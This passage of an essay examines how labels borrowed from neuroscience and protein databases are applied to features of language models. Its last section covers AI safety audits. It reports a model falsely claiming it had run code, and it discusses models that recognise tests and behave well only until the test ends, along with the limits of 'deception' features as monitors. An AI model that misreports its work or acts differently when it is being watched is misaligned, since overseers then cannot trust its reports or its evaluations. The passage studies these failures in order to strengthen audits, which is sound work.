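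Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tested the same model differently, by adjusting an image step by step to raise one region's predicted response above the average for the rest of the cortex. For the FFA, all five attempts produced shapes like eyes, noses or mouths. These shapes did not come from an image generator trained on real pictures, because the researchers did not use one. For the parahippocampal place area, all five attempts produced parallel lines, which the researchers decline to call scenes.

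Bladon and Bent explain in advance how they would interpret the images. If the image for the FFA showed a face, that would mean TRIBE v2 had learned a piece of the brain's organisation, while anything else would suggest a superficial fit to the data. An image without a face would therefore have counted against TRIBE v2, not against the name "face". This is a sensible way to test an encoding model, but it means the images can't also be evidence for the region's name.

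They were also fairly lenient towards the model. The title reports success, although the place area's lines were a partial failure. They disclose that they replaced one of the FFA images in their main figure with the clearest face the method had produced. The best FFA image had a predicted response of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the one photograph of a real face that they tried, so TRIBE v2's FFA may respond to something that ordinary faces contain only weakly. It would be circular to use these images to name face features in V-JEPA 2, the video model that supplied TRIBE v2's visual features.

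### Removing the predicted feature

Failure is easier to recognise in a test that edits the picture. *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex* (Grosbard, Geva and Yovel, 2026) introduces MINE, a method whose encoding model predicts each voxel's response from the internal activity of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. For each voxel and photograph, MINE identifies the 50 pieces of LLaVA's activity that contributed most to the prediction and translates them into words. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then turns those words into a description of what the voxel was responding to.

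An image-editing model then removed the described content from the photograph or added it to a photograph that activated the voxel weakly. The predicted response fell when the content was removed and rose when it was added, as it should if the description is right. Adding content based on the 50 most important pieces also worked better than adding content based on random pieces. The researchers also tested the method on artificial neurons whose preferences they had chosen, and it recovered those preferences.

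In this test, a disagreement would have counted against the description, whether or not the description matched what the region is known for. But as with BrainTRACE, the responses to the edited pictures are predictions. Here they come from the same encoding model that suggested the descriptions, so the test can repeat that model's mistakes. Grosbard and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is causal for the model but only correlational for the brain.

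They also point out that LLaVA's training biases the descriptions towards certain words, such as "person" instead of "torso" or "neck". Suppose a voxel responds to necks but gets the label "person" for this reason. If someone then uses the voxel to name one of LLaVA's features, both the voxel's label and the feature's name will have come from LLaVA.

### Copied labels in protein databases

Biologists have had this problem for much longer and have measured it. Laboratory tests of what a protein does are slow, so databases label most proteins automatically, often by copying the label of a similar sequence. Similar sequences can have different functions, so a copied label can be wrong, and the mistake can then be copied again.

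Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 7,255 database entries labelled as members of 37 families of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They chose families that earlier experiments had described well. To pass, an entry had to resemble its labelled family closely enough and contain the parts known to be essential for the reaction.

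In Swiss-Prot, which experts curate by hand, the error rate was close to 0% for most enzyme families. In three databases that relied mainly on automatic labels, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across six larger groups of enzymes. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong. These families were probably harder to label than average, because each has close relatives that catalyse different reactions.

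In one large database, almost none of the entries submitted in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Of the errors, 85% were labels more specific than the evidence justified, much like calling a feature "recognises people" when the evidence supports only "responds to faces". Schnoes and colleagues also found signs that labels had been copied. One protein labelled "mandelate racemase" looked like a different enzyme, and 11 very similar sequences shared that label. When the researchers rechecked a sample of 111 wrong entries, 96% still had the same label.

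Later work suggests that the problem persisted. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tried to produce 122 proteins from one class of enzymes and tested 65. From the results and the structure of the sequences, they concluded that at least 78% of the 1,058 sequences in the class were mislabelled. They also found that nearly 18% of all sequences in the BRENDA enzyme database did not resemble any experimentally studied member of their class. Some of those labels could still be right, because unrelated enzymes can catalyse the same reaction.

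Machine learning has added new ways to copy existing labels. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) checked a model's labels for 453 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 245 (54%) conflicted with existing evidence. Another 121 agreed with UniProt, the main protein database, but 87% of those were already in the version of UniProt used to train the model, so only about 16 could be independent confirmation. Only three of the model's labels were both new to UniProt and confirmed by published work.

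UniProt has a curated part, Swiss-Prot, and a much larger unreviewed part, TrEMBL. According to *UniProt*, a 2023 description of the database, more than 8,000 rules transfer information from Swiss-Prot to TrEMBL. *EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2022* reports that machine learning has labelled 50 million previously uncharacterised proteins in UniProt. ProtNLM, one of the models now in use, was trained partly on the names of millions of UniProt proteins, according to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*. A name borrowed from UniProt could therefore be an expert's conclusion or another model's prediction.

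### Features named from these databases

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They compared each feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural patterns. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no feature matched any of these concepts.

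Borrowing works fairly well here because ESM-2 learned from sequences without seeing the labels, and curated labels are usually accurate. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because some Swiss-Prot labels are predictions from sequence similarity, which ESM-2 could also have learned. Curation also takes a lot of work. Rembeza and Engqvist note that TrEMBL had nearly 185 million proteins while Swiss-Prot had reviewed only about 0.3% as many, and experiments have concentrated on a few well-studied organisms.

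Simon and Zou sometimes took a disagreement as a sign that the database was incomplete. Feature 939 was strongly active on a short sequence called a Nudix box in a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot. They found the missing label in another database, InterPro. Checking a second database is better than declaring a discovery outright, but InterPro also identifies such patterns from sequences, so a laboratory test would be stronger. They give examples of missing labels but no overall rate, so it is hard to know how often the feature was right and the database wrong.

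*RumiFold* (2026) is stricter and counts every missing Swiss-Prot label against the feature. By this standard, 13.7% of one model's features received a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The paper describes its scores as lower bounds, which is reasonable if missing labels are the only problem. But wrong labels could make the scores too high, especially if the database and the model have the same errors for similar sequences.

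*ProtSAE* (2025) introduces labels earlier, using database annotations to guide the SAE's training. This may produce more useful features, but it also partly builds in their agreement with the annotations, as with Andric's frequency axis.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 features of a protein model, all of which GPT-5 had described. A simple classifier used the features active on a protein to choose among 161 enzyme classes. It was right in 78.9% of cases, close to the 80.5% achieved by searching for similar sequences. The classifier used only the features' activity and was tested on Swiss-Prot labels, so errors in the GPT-5 descriptions would not affect its accuracy. They would affect the explanations of its predictions, which could give a wrong reason for a correct class.

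### Recording where a label came from

Schnoes and colleagues recommend that databases tag each label with an evidence code, which shows what kind of evidence supports the label. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, already has such codes. *Functional unknomics* uses them to score how much biologists know about each protein. By default, a label from a direct laboratory test has a weight of 0.8, a label based on sequence similarity has 0.5, and an entry with no data has 0.

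Each label needs a record of the label or data it came from. A code for the type of evidence is not enough to detect a copy, because two labels can both be based on similarity and come from the same original mistake. For a protein, the source could be a particular experiment or the database entry that someone copied. For a brain region, the record should include whether the responses were measured or predicted, which model's features went into the description, and who or what chose the words.

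Suppose three databases all list a protein as binding zinc. Before checking them, a biologist thinks there is a 20% chance that it does, or odds of 1 to 4. If each label were independent evidence with a Bayes factor of 4, together they would multiply the odds by 64, to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But the records show that the second database copied the first, and that the third got its label from a model trained on the second. The three labels then count as one piece of evidence, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

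## Names of mental abilities applied to language models

Researchers now name parts of language models after "reasoning", "working memory" and "theory of mind" (the ability to think about what others believe and want). Recording where a label came from helps only if people agree on what the label means. Biologists broadly agree on what it means for a protein to bind zinc, and most people can tell whether a photograph contains a face, but psychologists agree much less about what these mental abilities are.

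### A list of abilities that may not fit the brain

*From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) compares psychology with biology. At the time, biology's Gene Ontology described more than 26,000 biological processes. Psychologists had no comparable list of the parts of the mind, and a textbook index was about the best substitute.

Even a familiar name for a mental ability can have several meanings. Poldrack and Yarkoni quote four published definitions of working memory. One covers keeping a limited amount of information active, while another covers manipulating information and using it to guide behaviour. A person who only holds a phone number in mind is using working memory by the first definition but arguably not by the second.

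Making a memory task harder can also change how people direct their attention or put them in a bad mood, so a brain region that responds more to the harder version could be responding to any of these changes. More than 1,800 papers have nonetheless used the phrase "working memory task" in their title or abstract, as if the task isolated a single process.

Poldrack and Yarkoni think it very unlikely that any one brain region or network corresponds neatly to working memory. They don't argue for dropping the term, however, because the only accurate replacement might be a list of mechanisms too long to use. They recommend a formal cognitive ontology that defines each term and its relation to the others. This would at least show when two researchers disagree only about a word. Ma and colleagues' eight functions for attention heads have the same ambiguity, because a head that matters for questions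 tagged "decision-making" gets a name that psychologists could interpret in several ways.

Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, measured how badly such terms fit the brain. They sorted 1,138 experiments into eleven domains, such as language, attention, emotion and vision. For each of 78 large brain regions, they calculated the share of its activations that came from each domain, after correcting for how many experiments each domain had. They then computed

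diversity = 1 − s / s_max

where s is the standard deviation of the eleven shares and s_max is its value when every activation comes from one domain. The score is 0 for a completely specialised region and 1 for a region that all eleven domains activate equally.

The left inferior temporal cortex scored 0.70, exactly the average. Language accounted for 34% of its activations, and reasoning, working memory and explicit memory for 12% each. If all eleven domains were equally likely beforehand, someone who saw this region active and guessed "language" would be right about a third of the time.

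Large regions may look diverse because they contain several specialised ones, so Anderson and Pessoa repeated the analysis with much smaller regions. Among the 595 that were active in at least five experiments, average diversity fell to 0.52, but only two regions had activations from a single domain. The 0.52 may be too low, because these regions had about eleven experiments each and diversity tended to rise with the number of experiments. But the same coordinates can fall on different functional areas in different people, which would make a specialised area look more diverse than it is.

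Anderson and Pessoa leave open two possibilities that would make the relation between brain regions and mental functions more orderly. Each region might perform one operation that many tasks need, although psychologists may not have a word for it. Or whole networks might be specialised even though their parts are not.

### The case for a language network

The brain's language network is probably the best example of a specialised network. Researchers locate it separately in each person by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) reports that defenders of this view describe the network as responding similarly to grammar and word meaning, in reading and listening, and across languages. They also find it distinct from regions for perception,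 movement, cognitive control and theory of mind.

Evidence from patients also suggests that the brain's language areas are specialized for language. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to these areas, who had severe problems with language but could largely still do arithmetic, reason and think about other people's minds. These findings do not contradict the weak Bayes factor that Poldrack found for Broca's area, because Poldrack placed the cube at the same coordinates for everyone instead of locating the language areas in each person.

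The name "language network" covers less than the everyday word "language" does. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world and draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. The paper identifies formal competence with the computations of the human language network, so the category has partly been fitted to the brain. Poldrack and Yarkoni would approve of revising psychology's terms this way, but the revision also makes the match between the term and the network less surprising.

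Some neuroscientists disagree with this account. Hanna and colleagues cite one critique of its reliance on fMRI selectivity and another of the division between formal and functional language. Still, "language" is much better supported than "working memory" as the name of a network.

### Thinking about minds or shifting attention

The right temporoparietal junction, near the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, has a more disputed role. Starting around 2000, laboratories in several countries found that this area and a few others were active when people thought about other people's thoughts.

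The usual localizer compares two kinds of story. In a false-belief story, a woman leaves her keys in a bowl, someone moves them while she is out, and the reader has to say where she will look. In a false-photograph story, a photograph or sign shows something that has since changed. Both require the reader to tell outdated information from the current situation, but only the false-belief story requires the reader to consider what someone believes.

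Saxe and Wexler (*Making sense of another mind*, 2005) found that the right temporo-parietal junction responded more when a character's belief or desire conflicted with what readers expected from the character's background. The other areas they examined were less selective. But an unexpected belief also surprises readers, and other researchers had found a similar area active when people shift their attention to something unexpected. *What gets the attention of the temporo-parietal junction?* (2010) describes the resulting "attention hypothesis" that experiments meant to vary what people think about minds really vary where they direct their attention.

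Mitchell (2008), in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, compared theory-of-mind and attention tasks and found activity consistent with a single shared region. However, attention alone cannot easily explain the localizer results. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* points out that both kinds of story in the localizer require the same shift away from current facts, so attention alone would produce no difference between them. The difference researchers find is evidence that the region has a role in thinking about minds, although it does not rule out a role in attention.

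In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) suspected that earlier scans had been too coarse. With higher resolution, they found that the activations for the two tasks overlapped only slightly, at their edges, and had peaks 6 to 10 mm apart. They concluded that these were two neighbouring regions.

Later work complicates this answer. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, scanned people during five tasks. One part of the right junction was active in all five, while other parts were specific to shifting attention, detecting a rare target or attributing beliefs. *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* cites a meta-analysis that linked the front of the area to both attention and theory of mind, and the back only to theory of mind.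 It still describes the debate as ongoing. Parisi, Mazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Updating in Attentional Orienting Relies on the Right Temporoparietal Junction*, used magnetic stimulation to test a third idea, that the area helps people update their understanding of a situation after something unexpected happens.

The name "theory of mind" therefore seems reasonable for part of the junction but misleading for the whole. Peaks 6 to 10 mm apart would both fit inside a cube like the one Poldrack used, so a language-model feature that matches such a patch of cortex could have to do with minds, attention or surprise. A researcher could test the feature on stories in which a character believes exactly what the reader expects, and on stories in which a bridge collapses on an empty road. A feature for beliefs should be active only for the first kind.

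### A brain localizer on a language model

Vision researchers had already run localizers on image models. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues ran the language localizer on ten language models as follows:

1. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve made-up words. These came from brain-imaging experiments, in which a person typically sees 96 of each.
2. They recorded every unit's output after each of the model's processing blocks. A version of Llama 3 has 32 blocks with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in all.
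3. They scored how reliably each unit preferred sentences.
4. They ranked the units by this score and called the top 1% the model's language network. In Llama 3, that is about 1,311 units.
5. They set the top units to zero and tested the model on language tasks, then did the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen units.

The score in step 3 is a t-value:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

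Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activity on sentences, and m₂ and s₂ are those of its activity on made-up words.

With the top 1% of units removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", and another produced fragments of punctuation. With random units removed, nearly all the example continuations still ended with "the lazy dog". Removing just 0.125% of units, about 164 in Llama 3, lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the human language network does.

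Hanna and colleagues doubt that these units form a language network. Some units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding those values can ruin a model's performance. They argue that the localizer tends to pick these outliers because of their size. Size alone doesn't explain this, since multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. But if a few outliers rank highly for some other reason, setting them to zero could cause most of the drop in performance, and a random 1% of units would usually exclude them. A fairer control would use random units with equally large values.

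The comparison with patients is also imperfect. AlKhamissi, who works at the Swiss university EPFL, likens the result in an EPFL article to strokes that severely impair language while "everything else is intact". But according to the paper, a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so cannot do any task presented in words. A patient who has lost language can still show an ability to add by working with written numerals. Researchers have fewer ways to separate language from other abilities in a model that receives only text.

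The same team tried localizers for two other brain networks. For theory of mind, they used ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories. For the multiple demand network, which is more active in people during difficult tasks of many kinds, they used hard and easy arithmetic. They found signs of specialised units for theory of mind in only four of ten models, and for reasoning in three.

Ten stories of each kind are too few to rank so many units reliably. If no unit in Llama 3 distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1% of the units, or 1,311, would still appear by chance to respond more strongly to false-belief stories at the 0.01 significance level, which is as many as the method selects. A localizer that always keeps the top 1% will return a "theory of mind network" for any model, including one with random weights, so the evidence has to come from what happens when researchers remove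 those units.

### Tests of the social and mathematical units

AlKhamissi and some of the same researchers ran a larger test in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, with Yassine Jamaa as first author. They tested eleven language models and five models that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They removed the 1% of units that scored highest on each localizer, then compared the damage with the effect of removing random units or the least active ones.

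Removing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing the control units on three theory-of-mind tests and three mathematics tests. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units hurt performance the most. Removing the units identified by the arithmetic localizer also hurt theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

This last result has plausible explanations. In people, the multiple demand network supports difficult tasks in general, so its counterpart in a model might well help with hard questions about beliefs. Low activity also doesn't mean that a unit is unused, because a model can use a low value as a signal. But neither point explains why removing the "theory of mind" units did no more harm than removing random ones, which is good evidence against the name for these models.

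Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, thought the earlier localizers were too small. They had GPT-5 write 100 new examples for each condition of four brain-imaging experiments, and they kept only units whose preference remained significant after correction for the number of units tested. One of their contrasts pairs the same story with two different questions. Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch changes the offer to one euro, and Ben rejects it. One question is about what Ben believes about Nora, and the other is about how much money he will have. Because the story is the same, a difference in activity cannot come from its wording or from how often it mentions people.

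Removing the selected units from 20 models reduced their performance on tests of theory of mind and pragmatics, which is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In the statistical analysis, theory of mind performance fell by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than when control units were removed. Removing the control units therefore caused a fall of about 0.19, roughly three-quarters as much. The figures for pragmatics were similar. The selected units seem to matter more than the controls, but most of the fall would also have occurred if control units had been removed instead.

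The effect came mainly from three of the eight localizers. The one built from stories about communication, which should have been especially relevant to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect. Removing the social units also harmed entity tracking (keeping track of what is where) about as much as it harmed the social tasks. This suggests that some of these units could be named for entity tracking instead. To answer a false-belief question, a model has to track which object was in which container, so a unit that helps with this would pass the localizer even if it had nothing to do with minds.

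Tsvilodub and colleagues present their results as suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share mechanisms, which is fair. Their new stories have not been tested on people in a brain scanner, so the evidence for a resemblance to the human network is weaker than it would be with the original materials.

### Starting from the task instead

With a localizer, researchers first find units that respond differently to two sets of text, then test whether those units affect the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues instead looked directly for a circuit for each of ten tasks, meaning a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to perform the task.

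One task was to choose the right verb after "The keys on the cabinet". To test a candidate circuit, they gave the model this phrase but replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are" to "is", the circuit is sufficient. They measured this with

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the intact model's score, m₀ is its score when all the activity comes from the changed phrase, and m_C is its score when only the circuit has its normal activity. They kept the smallest circuit for which F was at least 0.85.

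Five tasks tested formal competence, such as grammar and plurals, and five tested functional competence, such as recalling capital cities or tracking objects in boxes. If the models had something like the human language network, the circuits for the formal tasks should have overlapped heavily. Instead, two formal circuits typically shared 15% of the connections found in either, compared with 11% both for two functional circuits and for a formal circuit paired with a functional one.

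A second measure gave more support to the division. When the researchers used the circuit from one formal task to perform another, the median F was 0.11. Between formal and functional tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A score of 0.11 is still low, so calling these circuits a "language network" would overstate how much they have in common.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer division in six larger models. They used 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail and had different answers. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activity between the two questions by how strongly the model's answer depended on that neuron. They then kept the top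 0.1% of neurons.

Tasks in the same group shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different groups. The researchers then replaced the neurons' activity with activity from the other question in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same group and 2.5% on tasks from other groups. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else, so the four groups probably do not come from vocabulary alone.

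The 25.9% average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which contributes about two-thirds of the pairs within groups because it has 20 of the 46 tasks. Many of those tasks are variants of arithmetic. Accuracy fell by 32.0% in formal reasoning, 20.4% in language, 16.0% in physical reasoning and 7.9% in social reasoning. If each group had equal weight, the average would be about 19%. The division still holds in every group, but it is weakest for social reasoning.

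The two studies of circuits and neurons agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, tasks of the same kind typically overlapped by 11% to 15%, though one study counted connections and the other counted neurons. Tasks of different kinds overlapped almost as much in Hanna and colleagues' models but much less in Han and colleagues', which is the main difference between the studies. This may be because larger models separate these abilities more. The choice of tasks may also matter, since six of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test grammar, and three of those six test agreement between words such as "this" and "man".

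Model size cannot explain why the localizers did so badly, because Jamaa and colleagues tested several of the same large models as Han and colleagues. The likelier reason is how the units were chosen. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so it is unsurprising that changing them affected the answer. Their finding that the effects mostly stayed within a group is more informative.

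### What justifies the name in people

Ten pairs of stories are enough to find the theory-of-mind regions in a new volunteer because many laboratories had already found these regions with other tasks, in roughly the same places. Similarly, comparing sentences with made-up words could not by itself show that a region deals with language, because the two differ in grammar, meaning, familiarity and predictability. The evidence for the name comes from patients with brain damage, experiments with speech and writing, and the regions' weak responses to music and arithmetic.

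A researcher who runs the localizer on a language model borrows the test and the name, but not the evidence from brain studies that supports the name. The researcher has to collect new evidence in the model, because a unit that detects odd spelling by switching off would also rank highly on the language localizer. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues collected some by testing their units on code and equations and then removing the units. Nobody has done as much for units named "theory of mind", and entity tracking remains a serious alternative explanation for what those units do.

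Collecting the evidence can also show that one name covers different things. When AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues set their language units to zero, the models could no longer understand a question. When Han and colleagues gave theirs the values they have for a similar sentence, the models made grammatical mistakes but could still reason, and accuracy on the other groups of tasks fell by less than 0.5%. Part of the difference arises because setting units to zero is more destructive. But the two teams also used different criteria to select their units. "Needed to process text at all" would describe the first set better than "language", and "affects grammar and word choice" would describe the second.

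Han and colleagues' other group names rely on the further assumption that each task engages the human brain network it was assigned to. They assigned tasks according to what each network is thought to do, and they note that many of the tasks have never been tested in a scanner. Their social group, for example, includes judging whether an action is morally wrong and working out how someone feels after winning a competition, as well as inferring beliefs. They suggest using language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then scanning people to check. Scans could also test their existing groups, starting with the nine social tasks.

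## What a borrowed label does to a safety audit

In a safety audit, a developer or an outside evaluator looks for signs that a model deceives people, evades oversight or helps with harmful tasks. Most of the evidence comes from the model's behaviour, but a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Some auditors therefore also examine its internal activity, which they can interpret only through labels. If an auditor misnames a "deception" feature, a company may release a model that it should have held back, so the mistake can do more harm than the wrong scientific claim that results when a researcher misnames a "theory of mind" unit.

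### Where the labels in current audits come from

Anthropic describes the audits of its Claude models in system cards, reports that it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it experimented with using SAE features to investigate the model's behaviour. In April, the card for Claude Mythos Preview included a separate section on work on the model's internal activity. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that work, the researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered most. These had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass".

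Guo, Li and Chen's results make gradients a sensible choice, but gradients can't show that "avoiding suspicion" correctly describes a feature.

Later in the year, Anthropic used a tool that writes a new description each time instead of relying on a fixed list of names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls it a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA takes the model's activity at one token and produces an explanation in English. The audit had these steps:

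1. Behavioural monitoring flagged transcripts as concerning, most of them from an early snapshot of the model.
2. An investigator based on Claude reviewed each transcript with the help of the NLA, looking for places where the model's internal activity differed from what it had written or went beyond it.
3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour.
4. People reviewed the patterns.

One pattern was awareness of having made something up. In a coding session, the model wrote two strategies for a browser game's computer opponent and reported that the second won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code in that session. The NLA's explanations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". A reader could tell from the transcript alone that the report was false. If the explanations are right, the model also represented the report as invented, which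 would make it a lie rather than a careless mistake.

An auditor could test this claim by making two edited versions of the session, one with a log of a simulation that the second strategy won and one with no log. Both would end with the same sentence about the runs, so only its truth would differ. If the NLA still produced "never actually ran it" for the version with the log, the explanation would be a poor guide to what the model represents. The card's section on this method gives examples and describes the human review, but gives no error rate for the explanations.

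A similar method produced a headline figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected this awareness to something the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

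The definition required the model's awareness to "shape a substantive choice", which is a causal claim. A judge who reads explanations of the model's activity can see that awareness and a choice occurred together, but not what would have happened without the awareness. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That seems right, and the way to find out is to rerun the same scenarios with the awareness suppressed.

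None of these labels comes from a brain region, and no published audit appears to rely on labels that do. Anthropic's work on emotion concepts comes closer to borrowing, because Sofroniew and colleagues took their labels from a list of emotion words. But they then tested some of the labels by steering the model.

Interpretability is also a small part of the evidence. The behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 involved about 4,100 investigations, and Anthropic used the NLA mainly to check whether the model might have fooled the auditors. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. A few wrong labels would probably not overturn that judgement, because it draws on so many kinds of evidence. However, labels matter most when a model's behaviour looks fine, and an auditor then has little else to check them against.

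### A map of cognitive functions

The nearest thing to an audit based on cognitive labels is a research project. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, adapted the methods of brain mapping to two Gemma 2 models and one Llama model. They built their map as follows:

1. They ran each model on datasets for many kinds of task and recorded its SAE features over the answers.
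2. They discarded features that were rarely active or that responded to almost everything, then grouped the rest by how similarly they responded. The smaller Gemma model had 270 groups, which they call parcels, the usual word for the patches in a brain atlas.
3. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, named each parcel after examining the text that activated it most. The names include "Country Identification" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation".
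4. They linked the parcels to 45 capabilities, such as verification and ethical reasoning, which they had collected from papers about language models.

They then compared good and bad answers. They attribute hallucination and social bias to faults in how the model selects and coordinates what it represents. They attribute sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and failure to refuse harmful requests to faults in how the model controls its behaviour.

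To detect these failures, they trained a classifier on twelve quantities, six calculated from parcels and six from capabilities. For hallucination, the average AUC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.681 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.840 in the larger one. For failure to refuse, it was 0.992 and 0.990. The failure-to-refuse scores are less impressive than they look, because the classifier uses activity from the finished answer, and a refusal reads very differently from a set of instructions. A program given only the text might do as well. Hallucination is a harder test because a false answer can read like a true one.

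They also steered the models by strengthening up to three parcels that had been too weak in bad answers and suppressing up to three that had been too strong. In the smaller Gemma model, this raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. A model that refused everything would score 100% on such a set, so an auditor would also need to know how often the steered model refuses harmless requests.

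Shuffling the 270 names among the parcels would show which of these results depend on the names. The steering would work as before, because the researchers chose parcels by their activity. The half of the classifier that uses parcels would also stay the same. The other half would change, because it relies on links between parcels and capabilities, and half the weight of each link comes from how similar their descriptions are. The names also affected the number of parcels, since the quality and distinctness of the descriptions made up 60% of the score used to choose 270.

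The explanation of the failures would not hold if the labels were shuffled. Sun and colleagues conclude that when a model fails to refuse, it has mainly lost control of its behaviour rather than failed to recognise harmful content. This would matter a great deal to an auditor, because it implies that the model recognised the harm and helped anyway. Their evidence is that parcels with labels such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation" were more active when the model refused, and parcels with labels such as "Illicit Behaviour Processing" were more active when it complied.

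But they measured this activity over the words of the answer. A refusal often mentions that something is illegal or unethical, and instructions for a crime describe illicit behaviour, so the parcels may have been responding only to what the model was writing. The steering result doesn't rule this out, because strengthening features that promote common refusal phrases would also produce refusals. A better test would measure the parcels at the end of the request, before the model writes anything.

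The parcel named "Country Identification" was more active when the model hallucinated on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but on plain factual questions it was more active when the model answered truthfully. Sun and colleagues suggest that hallucination has different causes in the two cases, which is plausible. Someone monitoring the parcel would still have to know what kind of question the model was answering to interpret its activity.

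The names passed some tests. Given only the parcels' descriptions, GPT-OSS-20B predicted which parcels would be active on 40 new datasets better than several baselines did. This was a fair test even though the same model had written the descriptions, because its predictions were scored against measured activity. Another test checked whether strengthening a parcel moved the model's answers towards the parcel's description. This test was easier to pass because it used the best result from several strengths and left out answers that had not changed.

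The names are therefore informative about what the parcels respond to, but it is much less clear that the parcel named "Legal-Moral Evaluation" evaluates anything. Sun and colleagues themselves caution that a task that requires memory in a person may only require a language model to look something up in the text it has been given.

### When a feature is active and when it is inactive

When a "deception" feature is active, an auditor may conclude that the model is deceiving someone. This inference requires specificity, meaning that the feature stays inactive on honest outputs. The auditor may also conclude from an inactive feature that the model is being honest, which requires sensitivity, meaning that the feature is active on nearly all deceptive outputs.

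Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are deceptive, and the feature is active on 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are deceptive, and the feature is active on 80 of them and on 495 of the 9,900 honest outputs. When the feature is active, the probability of deception is 80/575, or about 14%. When it is inactive, the probability is 20/9,425, or about 0.2%.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the label is wrong, and that a wrongly named feature is active on 5% of all outputs, deceptive or not. The probability that the feature is active on a deceptive output becomes

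0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50

and the two probabilities of deception become

active: 0.01 × 0.50 / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.092

inactive: 0.01 × 0.50 / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.0053

| Probability of deception | Label right | 40% chance that it is wrong | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 14% | 9% | 1% |
| Feature inactive | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |

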